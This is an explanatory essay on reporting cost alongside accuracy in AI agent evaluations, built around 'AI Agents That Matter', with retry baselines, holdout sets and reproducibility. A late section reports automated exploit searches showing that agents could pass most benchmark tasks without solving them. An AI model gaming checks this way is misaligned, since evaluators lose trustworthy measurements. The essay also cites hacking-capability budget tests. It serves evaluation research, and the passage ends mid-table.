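# "AI Agents That Matter": reporting cost alongside accuracy in agent evaluations

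## What an agent benchmark measures and what a run costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and have mostly published only each agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes correctly. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argued that accuracy means little unless readers also know what the run cost, whether the test contained material that the agent's developers had not seen, and how to repeat the run.

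"AI Agents That Matter" treats the difference between agents and other software built on language models as a matter of degree, with no sharp line between them. A system is more of an agent if it works in a complicated environment, if its user supervises it less, and if the model rather than a fixed program decides what happens next. SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built to repair software, is a clear case. The model receives a bug report and a code repository. At each step it writes a short piece of reasoning and a command, and the software executes the command and returns the output. The model searches the repository, opens files, edits lines and runs tests until it submits a repair.

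The prompts, tools and control code around the model are the scaffold. Many developers say "harness" instead, and usage has not settled: Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* grew out of one contributor's complaint that the explanations on offer at a 2026 conference did not agree. The scaffold has a large effect on the bill. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which providers count and price the use of a model.)

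SWE-agent's developers tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A solution counts as correct if the project's tests pass afterwards. Using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 tasks, or 12.5%, the best result as of spring 2024. That score reflects both the model and the scaffold, at a particular level of spending that a table of accuracies leaves out.

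### Why agents cost so much to run

Inference cost is what it costs to run a model or agent on tasks, as opposed to training it. Providers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes, so for a single run

cost = (input tokens × price per input token) + (output tokens × price per output token).

In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A chatbot reply with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out would have cost $0.025. An agent run with 400,000 tokens in and 10,000 out would have cost $4.30. Prices also vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a million input tokens cost $15 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

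Agents process so many input tokens because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the simplest scaffolds resend the whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands and output. After 30 steps the history is 60,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 input tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Some scaffolds limit this growth by trimming the history. SWE-agent, for example, shortens every output except the last five to a single line.

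*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running eight models four times on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn coding question. Most of the expense was input, even though providers now offer caching, where they store context they have already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. At the prices in the study, a million GPT-5 tokens cost $1.25 as fresh input, $0.125 as cached input and $10 as output. For the same agent on the same task, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest.

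SWE-agent's developers limited spending to $4 per task. If a run exceeded that limit, the software submitted whatever edits existed at that point. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses this cap to show how expensive evaluation can be, since one pass through the benchmark could cost more than $8,000. The exact maximum for all 2,294 tasks is $9,176.

The actual bill was probably lower, though the published average doesn't show how much lower. Yang and colleagues reported $1.59 per task with GPT-4 Turbo, against $0.13 for a simple method that retrieved relevant files and called the model once. But they averaged over solved tasks only, and about seven in eight tasks went unsolved. Failed attempts tend to be longer, and Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight models failed than on tasks that all eight solved. The average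 therefore probably understates what a buyer would pay, since the buyer also pays for failed attempts.

### The paper and its five claims

Kapoor and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 1 July 2024. Its best-known finding, on cost, was two months old by then, according to *New paper*, the group's blog post announcing the work. A revised version appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in May 2025. The preprint record has only the 2024 text, so readers can easily mistake it for the latest version. The revision surveys 33 agent benchmarks, up from 17 in the first version. Both versions leave open whether planning, reflection and debugging steps help agents write code, but the revision is more careful, adding that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had made impressive gains with methods of this kind.

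The five claims are the same in both versions:

1. Evaluations of agents must control for cost, because calling a model repeatedly can raise accuracy, and on the programming benchmark HumanEval simple retry methods matched elaborate agents for much less money.
2. Developers who optimize accuracy and cost together can build agents that are cheaper and about as accurate.
3. People who develop models and people who build products with them need different benchmarks.
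4. Many agent benchmarks lack an adequate holdout set (test material kept from developers), which leaves room for overfitting, meaning high scores that come from features of the benchmark and do not carry over to other tasks.
5. Agent evaluations lack standard procedures, so other researchers often cannot reproduce the results, and errors tend to inflate the scores.

### Comparing agents on two measures

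When agents are compared on both cost and accuracy, no single agent may be best. One can still rule out any agent, or mixture of agents, that an alternative beats on both measures. Those that remain form the Pareto frontier. On a chart with cost along the bottom and accuracy up the side, the frontier runs along the upper left edge of the points.

The mixtures need some explanation. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $1 each and agent B solves 80% at $5 each. A user with many tasks can toss a coin for each one and send half to A and half to B. On average this user pays $3 per task and solves 70%. More generally, sending a share *p* of tasks to A and the rest to B gives

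average cost = *p* × cost of A + (1 − *p*) × cost of B,

and the same formula with accuracies in place of costs gives the average accuracy. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line between the two agents on the chart. Now take an agent C that solves 66% of tasks at $3. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, since A is less accurate and B is more expensive. The coin-toss does beat it, with 70% for the same money, so C is not on the frontier.

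For this reason Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve, which has no inward dents because a straight line between neighbouring agents would fill them. The argument holds only for users with enough tasks for averages to matter. Someone with one important task gets either A or B from the coin-toss, and might reasonably prefer C. The curve is also based on averages over a few runs, so an agent close to it could fall on either side of it by chance.

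Cost has two parts. The fixed cost is what a developer pays once to tune an agent for a kind of task, for example by trying different prompts. The variable cost is what the user pays on every run, calculated with the token formula above. The total over *n* runs is the fixed cost plus *n* times the variable cost. If an extra $3 of tuning cuts the cost of a run from $0.005 to $0.003, the tuning pays for itself after 1,500 runs. The fixed cost hardly matters for a product that handles millions of requests, but it may be most of the total for a one-off analysis. "AI Agents That Matter" defines both parts to exclude maintenance and human labour such as data annotation.

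### Research questions and buying decisions

How useful dollar costs are depends on why someone runs a benchmark. In what Kapoor and colleagues call model evaluation, researchers want to learn which changes, such as to the training data or architecture, improve a model. In downstream evaluation, a developer wants to choose a model or agent for a product.

Dollar prices are awkward for model evaluation. They tend to fall, which makes results from different years hard to compare, and a large company may be able to charge less simply because it operates at scale, which makes the comparison between models unfair. Researchers therefore usually compare models at equal training compute or equal size. A product developer needs an evaluation that reflects these price differences, because the right choice may change if a model's price halves.

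Research on scaffolds falls somewhere in between. Under the first claim, researchers should control for cost even if they care only about which agent designs work. In practice, this conflicts little with keeping dollars out of scientific comparisons when the agents call the same model. If the model's input and output prices fall by the same proportion, every agent's cost falls by that proportion, and an agent that cost twice as much as another still does.

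Model developers sometimes report a proxy for cost instead of the price. In April 2024 the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B with a chart that compared models by their number of active parameters. Mixtral models consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, and the active parameters are the ones used for that token. The chart made an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appear to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. One plausible reason is that a host has to keep all the sub-networks in memory, including those a particular token doesn't need. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral picked the measure because it flattered Mistral's models, and they worry that every developer will choose measures that flatter its own. Anyscale's price is only one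 host's price in one month, but it is the kind of price customers pay.

Hosts charge different amounts for the same model, they can change prices overnight, and some give discounts for bulk use. The group therefore recommends publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that later readers can recalculate the costs with current prices. For example, if the input price halved, anyone with the two token counts could calculate that the $4.30 run described earlier would now cost $2.30. The group also built a small web page that does this for its own results.

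This is a good rule, but two totals are no longer enough. A million input tokens to GPT-5 can cost $1.25 or, if cached, a tenth of that, so readers need separate counts for cached and uncached tokens. Token counts are also a poor substitute for dollars when comparing agents, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and using fewer tokens does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

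### Questions about novels

NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about 88 novels, is a sensible research test that can mislead a buyer. It tests models that accept very long inputs by giving them a whole novel followed by all the questions about it (between 5 and 100) at once. This is efficient and does no harm when testing long-input models, but a reader using a question-answering product would probably ask one question at a time.

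Kapoor and colleagues compared two ways of answering the multiple-choice questions with GPT-4. The first gave the model the entire novel, as the benchmark does. The second used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software indexes the novel in advance, finds the ten 1,000-character passages most relevant to a question, and gives the model only those. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures and assumes no caching.

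| | Retrieved passages | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.89% | 67.81% |
| Full benchmark, questions asked together for whole novels | $52.80 | $99.80 |
| One question about a new novel | $0.05 | $1.12 |
| Each further question, asked separately | $0.02 | $1.12 |

On NovelQA, retrieval costs about half as much as the whole-novel method, but for a single question about a new novel it costs about one twenty-second as much. Of the $99.80 spent on the whole-novel method, $98.09 went on feeding in the novels, and the benchmark spreads that expense over every question about a book. A user who asks questions one at a time pays it each time. "AI Agents That Matter" estimates that asking the roughly 2,300 questions separately would have cost about $2,590 with the whole-novel method. NovelQA's developers never offered it as a guide for buyers, but product developers commonly consult benchmarks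 of this kind.

The group ran each method only once, at May 2024 prices, because of the expense. Having only one run matters more for the accuracy figures than for the costs. NovelQA's developers had reported 71% for GPT-4, three points above the new result, so the near-identical accuracies show only that the two methods are close. The 22-fold difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance in one run. Caching would change the last row of the table most. At a 90% discount, like the one for GPT-5, a further question to the whole-novel method would cost about 11 cents instead of $1.12 if it came before the stored copy expired. Retrieval would still be about five times cheaper, and the first question about a new novel would cost as much as before.

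## Why accuracy should be compared at a known cost

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Developers adjust this with a setting called temperature, which determines how much chance enters the choice of each word, but answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero. An agent that attempts a task several times therefore has several chances to get it right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

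1 − (1 − p)^N.

With *p* = 0.3, five attempts bring this to 83%. The extra attempts raise the score only if the agent can tell which answer is right. A majority vote helps to some extent. Where a cheap check exists, such as the tests that come with many programming problems, software can simply keep calling the model until an answer passes. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if any of AlphaCode's ten best answers was correct.)

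A developer can therefore climb a leaderboard by spending more, without a better idea of how to build an agent, and a table of accuracies doesn't show whether a high score came from the spending or the idea. Retrying may make a good product, but researchers learn nothing about agent design from it, so "AI Agents That Matter" argues for cost controls in pure research too. This reasoning shows only that spending could explain a high score, and an experiment was needed to find out whether it did for real agents.

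### Retrying on HumanEval

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems. Each comes with a few example tests, and a separate set of tests decides whether a solution counts as correct. In April 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reran three agents that had reported high scores on it and whose code was public. LDB debugs a program that has failed its tests, LATS explores alternative ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again. The group compared them with a single call to GPT-4 and with three simple baselines, which see only the example tests:

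- **Retry** calls GPT-4 at temperature zero and runs the code on the example tests. If the code fails, it calls GPT-4 again, up to five times in all, and submits the first solution that passes.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and 0.5 for the last two, so that later attempts differ more from the first.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4, stopping as soon as a solution passes.

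The table gives averages over five runs, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets. Every agent except escalation used GPT-4 alone.

| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost, 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
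| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |

LDB scored a tenth of a point higher than warming, or about a sixth of one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Reflexion cost twice as much as a single call to GPT-4 and on average scored slightly lower.

Plain GPT-4 is not on the Pareto frontier, even though nothing else in the table beats it on both cost and accuracy. Sending 76% of problems to warming and 24% to escalation costs 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27 = $1.93, the same as plain GPT-4, and solves 0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0% = 91.2% of them, which is more than plain GPT-4 solves.

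Kapoor and colleagues write that LDB costs over 50% more than warming, but this isn't true of every LDB variant. One in which GPT-4 writes the code and GPT-3.5 debugs it scored 91.0% for $2.19, less than warming's $2.45. This variant isn't on the frontier, because a mixture of warming and escalation gets about 92.2% for the same $2.19, but a buyer choosing between single agents might well pick it.

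"AI Agents That Matter" also repeats the experiment with the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, in case the newer versions had been trained on HumanEval's problems. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB 91.2% for $9.31 and LATS 83.5% for $360.02. This time escalation was both more accurate and cheaper than plain GPT-4, scoring 87.6% for $0.42 against 86.5% for $2.94.

These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that three well-known agent designs had no measurable advantage over retrying on HumanEval. GPT-4 alone solves nine in ten of these problems, which leaves little room for a better design to improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

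### Tuning for cost and accuracy together

Once evaluations report cost, developers can try to reduce it. "AI Agents That Matter" demonstrates this using HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article, and DSPy, a framework that builds prompts automatically. DSPy improves accuracy by putting worked examples in the prompt, up to eight by default. These examples add to the input cost of every call.

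Kapoor and colleagues modified DSPy to search for settings that gave high accuracy while using few tokens for the examples in the prompt. The search varied the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether the prompt included formatting instructions. They ran the search on 100 training questions and tested the result on 200 others, counting a question as correct if the agent retrieved every article needed to answer it. The variable cost was 53% lower than with DSPy's own optimizers for GPT-3.5 and 41% lower for Llama-3-70B.

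Accuracy was similar. With GPT-3.5, the jointly tuned agent averaged 50.9%, compared with 47.0% for DSPy's few-shot optimizer (which picks examples without a lengthy search) and 49.5% for its random search. With Llama-3-70B, it averaged 60.1%, compared with 62.2% for the few-shot optimizer and 61.7% for random search. With Llama, the saving may have come with a real but small loss of accuracy, about two points. The published ranges aren't enough to tell, because they cover repeated tests of one tuned agent and don't include chance variation in the tuning itself.

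With GPT-3.5, the joint tuning search cost $2.714, compared with $0.029 for the few-shot optimizer, but it cut the cost of each question from $0.00384 to $0.00174. Dividing the extra $2.685 by the saving of $0.0021 per question gives a break-even point of about 1,280 questions. The same calculation for Llama-3-70B gives about 1,330. Random search is also expensive to run, so compared with it, joint tuning recovers its extra cost after about nine questions with GPT-3.5 and is cheaper from the first question with Llama.

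Much of the saving was possible because DSPy's defaults ignored cost. Kapoor and colleagues present their method as a starting point and expect later methods to beat it easily.

### The limits of retrying

Retrying works well on HumanEval partly because the problems include example tests that the agent can check its answers against. Most tasks don't come with a reliable check, and three of the same researchers soon asked what happens when the check makes mistakes. An agent whose correct answer is rejected loses an attempt but can try again. If the check accepts a wrong answer, however, the agent submits it, and a larger budget cannot help.

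This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the check passes every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the correct share is

p / (p + f(1 − p)),

a simple case of a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives for more general conditions. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, unlimited attempts reach 81%. For a harder task with *p* = 0.05, the same check allows only 34%. Escalation's low score on HumanEval in the main experiment is an instance of the problem: cheap models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests and failed the real ones, so GPT-4 never got its turn.

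In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted solutions that passed the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, and used much more thorough test suites to determine whether those solutions were correct. Solutions that passed the standard tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, the ceiling on accuracy from repeated attempts was below the accuracy of a single call to GPT-4o, so no budget would have let them catch up. They also assigned a value of 1 to each correct solution and a penalty between 0 and 8 to each wrong one that passed. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and for some weak models with high penalties it was zero.

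Iyengar's replication is consistent with this, even though it found that wrong answers from stronger models were more likely to pass HumanEval's standard tests, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are more plausible, but it makes far fewer of them. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, about 3% of its passing answers are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, about 12% of its passing answers are wrong.

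Attempts are also less independent than the formula at the start of this section requires. Llama-3-8B solves problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% instead from the measured success rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Thousands of attempts raise the figure to 98%, but a majority vote still picks the right answer only about 43% of the time.

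On hard tasks without a good check, a developer cannot reach a top score just by retrying, so a high score there is better evidence of a good agent than it was on HumanEval. Retrying still raises scores on harder benchmarks, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from 2025 and 2026 submit answers repeatedly on five demanding benchmarks. Crediting a run if any submission was correct raised scores by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Much of the gain from retrying depends on that feedback, which a user often lacks.

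### The o1 revision

In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that there was a "lack of evidence" that planning, reflection and similar methods improved accuracy, and that there was too much optimism about them. In the 2025 version of the paper, they changed "lack of evidence" to "lack of clarity". Between the two versions, experiments by the research group Epoch AI suggested that GPT-4o could not match o1 through retries and reflection, even after accounting for inference compute.

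Holding compute equal showed that o1's advantage did not come only from using more compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement to a new kind of training, in which the model practises reasoning, without a large increase in training compute. This result is weaker evidence about LATS or Reflexion, which use an external scaffold to add reflection to a model that has had no such training. Whether such scaffolds are worth their cost still has to be tested on each benchmark.

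Models like o1 also make cost harder to judge. The number of calls used to be a natural measure of spending, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, which runs a competition on abstract visual puzzles, complained that OpenAI had fixed one level of thinking time and hidden that choice from developers. It concluded that two systems' scores can no longer be compared without accounting for their compute efficiency.

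### Budget limits in safety tests

Safety evaluators have the opposite worry, that a tight budget may make a dangerous model look harmless when they test whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested this on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

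The token limit can greatly change headline estimates. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the strongest models on hacking tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The estimated rate of progress over the previous year was also about 60% higher at the larger limit, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

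None of this justifies hiding cost. Kapoor and colleagues reply in their 2025 version that cost measurements show whether a dangerous capability is affordable, which can help people anticipate a problem before it spreads. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that a terrorist group that stole a model would struggle to use it if running it required a lot of money or hardware.

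For the hacking tasks, however, almost any criminal could afford a budget that is generous by the standards of benchmarks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker would want to know the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. With a very small budget, this figure is high because hardly any attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI found this dip in its own data and suggests that evaluators use it when choosing a budget.

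### Publishing scores at several budgets

Evaluators could satisfy both sides by publishing a curve of accuracy against token budget instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run a large token limit and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded within that budget, so one set of runs is enough to plot the whole curve.

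The curves had very different shapes. The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically use (or the highest typical budget, if they vary) and the study's own limit.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Study's limit, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
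| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, a reader who saw only the usual score could not tell that FrontierMath had room to rise and HealthBench had almost none. McFadyen and colleagues want both ends of the curve for reasons similar to those of Kapoor's group. The high end indicates what a well-funded actor could achieve, and the low end what a poorly funded one could.

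*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) plots such curves in dollars for security agents. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per challenge, or 76.1% counting only the successes that cost $0.80 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% with the $2.10 limit, and its runs cost three times as much in total as DeepSeek's under the lower limit. On defensive work, which involved investigating past attacks in security logs, doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 in a separate run added only 0.9 points. For this model at least, extra spending increased success much more in attack than in defence.

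Curves of this kind have weaknesses. Kassianik and colleagues' agents weren't told their budgets, and an agent told that it had $0.80 might have worked differently from one stopped after spending that much. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run if any of its submissions was correct. That suits hacking, where the attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it overstates how useful an agent is for medical advice, where the patient can't tell which answer is good. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Their curves also count total tokens, so readers still need prices and a breakdown by token type to work out what someone could afford.

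Testing at large token budgets remains expensive. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for any of seven models on simulated network attacks. AISI's hacking results improve by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gains about as much as going from 1 to 2 million but can use 25 times as many extra tokens. A curve that is still rising gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Within those limits, publishing the curve serves both purposes better than reporting a single score at a single budget.

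### How far the norm has spread

*New paper* reports the group's impression that charts of accuracy against cost had become increasingly common by July 2024, two months after the group first published its finding, but the post gives no count. After o1's release, ARC Prize, which already enforced an efficiency limit on winning entries, predicted that many more such charts would follow. It also noted that OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave no efficiency figures.

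AISI has gone furthest of the organizations discussed here. It now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how reliably they succeed at each. It is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a result is informative, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. Its curves mostly show budgets in tokens, though it has published dollar costs for its hacking tests.

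*The Capability Frontier* extends the idea by building a Pareto frontier from several models and repeated runs. It also corrects for a bias that affects any such chart. When scores are noisy, the agents with the highest scores got them partly by luck. The same objection applies to the frontier drawn from HumanEval, which used five runs per agent.

Other benchmarks disclose limits in forms that are hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues found that TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro did not report token budgets directly. Published evaluations on them limited time or the number of turns instead, so the researchers had to estimate the token equivalent from their own runs. In March 2026 AISI described the reporting of limits as "not yet consistent", and Kassianik and colleagues observed in July that security evaluations commonly measure peak performance under generous budgets. In November, *Inference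 for Reasoning Models* (2026) still urged evaluators to state the generation budget and what happens when a model reaches it. Kapoor and colleagues asked for more than a disclosed limit, since a cap of $4 per task doesn't show whether the average run cost $4 or 40 cents.

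## Held-out tests, shortcuts and scores that cannot be reproduced

Knowing what a run cost is little help if the developers built their agent around the test questions. Language models have a similar problem called contamination, where benchmark questions end up in the training data and the model memorizes some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting much more serious for agents, because a developer can write knowledge of the test straight into the scaffold. Agent benchmarks are also small, typically a few hundred tasks, so in the extreme case a developer could store every answer in a lookup table and score 100% with an agent that can't do anything else. A lookup table is easy to spot in the code, but a prompt full of tips that suit the benchmark is much harder to tell from ordinary engineering.

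The standard protection in machine learning is a holdout set, preferably a secret one.

### Four levels of generality

What to hold out depends on what the agent is for. An agent that programs only in Python falls short if the benchmark was meant to find a general programmer, but is fine otherwise. "AI Agents That Matter" distinguishes four levels of generality and argues that the more general the agent should be, the more the held-out material should differ from what developers can see. The last column of the table gives the number of benchmarks in the group's survey that have a suitable holdout.

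| Level | What to hold out | Example | Suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one kind of problem in a stable form | Similar samples | MBPP's test set has beginners' Python problems like those in its training set | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific: one task under changing conditions | Samples from a different distribution | WebShop's developers also tried their shopping agent on real sites such as Amazon | 4 of 10 |
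| Domain-general: any task in one domain | Whole tasks | Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, holds out two entire categories of website | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general: many domains | Whole domains | A benchmark of coding and mathematics could hold out web browsing | 0 of 3 |

Eight of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout. Another eight had one at too low a level, apparently including the group's own CORE-Bench, whose training and test papers come from the same scientific disciplines. The remaining 17 had no holdout and, by the group's count, no stated plan for one.

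These counts involve a good deal of judgement. Kapoor and colleagues generously counted a suitable holdout as existing if a benchmark's developers said they intended to create one. But their list of 17 includes MINT and τ-bench, although they note that the developers of both planned to add new tasks. They often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers had in mind, and a lower guess would have made some of the rejected holdouts acceptable.

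Among the 17 benchmarks in the 2024 version, Kapoor and colleagues found 5 with a suitable holdout and 7 with neither a holdout nor a plan for one. The suitable share was slightly lower in the larger survey, at 24% compared with 29%. The group took its benchmarks from existing collections and its own reading rather than from a random sample, so the difference doesn't show that practice got worse.

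### STeP on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. It has no held-out tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues examined its leaderboard in 2024, an agent called STeP led with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent.

STeP has a library of 14 hand-written policies, which are prompts with instructions for a subtask such as searching a list of orders. The model calls policies as needed, and one policy can call another. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) write in *SteP* that they designed the policies by grouping WebArena tasks that work the same way. They report a success rate of 33.5% on 804 of WebArena's 812 tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues found no clear reason for the omission of the other eight. Counting those eight as failures would lower the score only to 33.2%.

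The policies are a bigger concern than the missing tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This always works on WebArena's frozen copy, but it would stop working if the real site changed its addresses. Even rare failures matter when a task has many steps. If each step fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, a task with *k* steps succeeds with probability

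(1 − q)^k.

With *q* = 2%, a 10-step task (about STeP's average length on WebArena) succeeds 82% of the time, and a 30-step task succeeds 55% of the time. The formula suits small, scattered failures better than a website redesign, which would break every task that relied on the old addresses and would not affect the others.

The published results only partly show how much of STeP's score depended on having seen the tasks. Sodhi and colleagues also tested an agent with the instructions from all the policies in one prompt, capped at 8,000 tokens. It scored 23%, compared with 15% for the best earlier GPT-4 agent and 33% for STeP. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from dividing up the instructions, which is a real design idea. On MiniWoB++, a simpler set of web tasks, STeP used worked examples from only 6 tasks and averaged 96% across 45, so the idea carries over to some extent.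 Kapoor and colleagues predict that STeP's accuracy would be drastically lower on unfamiliar websites, where its policies wouldn't apply, but they didn't test this, and it can't be tested with WebArena.

"AI Agents That Matter" also concedes that STeP's design made sense for its purpose, which was to combine policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance. A company that wants to automate the same few airline bookings every day may need such an agent. But the leaderboard could mislead someone who uses it to choose an agent for the web in general.

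### Whose job is it to prevent shortcuts?

Kapoor and colleagues make benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. This argument is persuasive for holdout sets, since one good set guards against shortcuts by any agent, including future ones. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an audit of the AutoLab benchmark, in which 24 tasks had exploitable shortcuts. Several agents solved such tasks without using the shortcuts, but the next agent might use them. The paper recommends keeping the scoring files out of the agent's reach, generating new secret test inputs for every run, and repeating the audit whenever the task or the scoring changes.

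*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated search for exploits in ten agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies use regularly. In nine of the ten, the search found ways to pass almost every task without solving it.

Even with a holdout set, an agent developer can leave out awkward tasks or name the wrong model in a paper. Unless benchmark developers run every evaluation themselves, they have to rely on agent developers to report accurately what they ran.

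### Published scores and reruns

Kapoor and colleagues found several inaccurate reports of this kind when they reran the HumanEval agents for their cost comparison. The table compares the published accuracies with the averages and ranges from their five runs.

| Agent | Published | Rerun average | Rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LDB, debugging Reflexion's code with GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
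| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB, debugging GPT-4's code with GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| Plain GPT-4, as reported by LDB's developers | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

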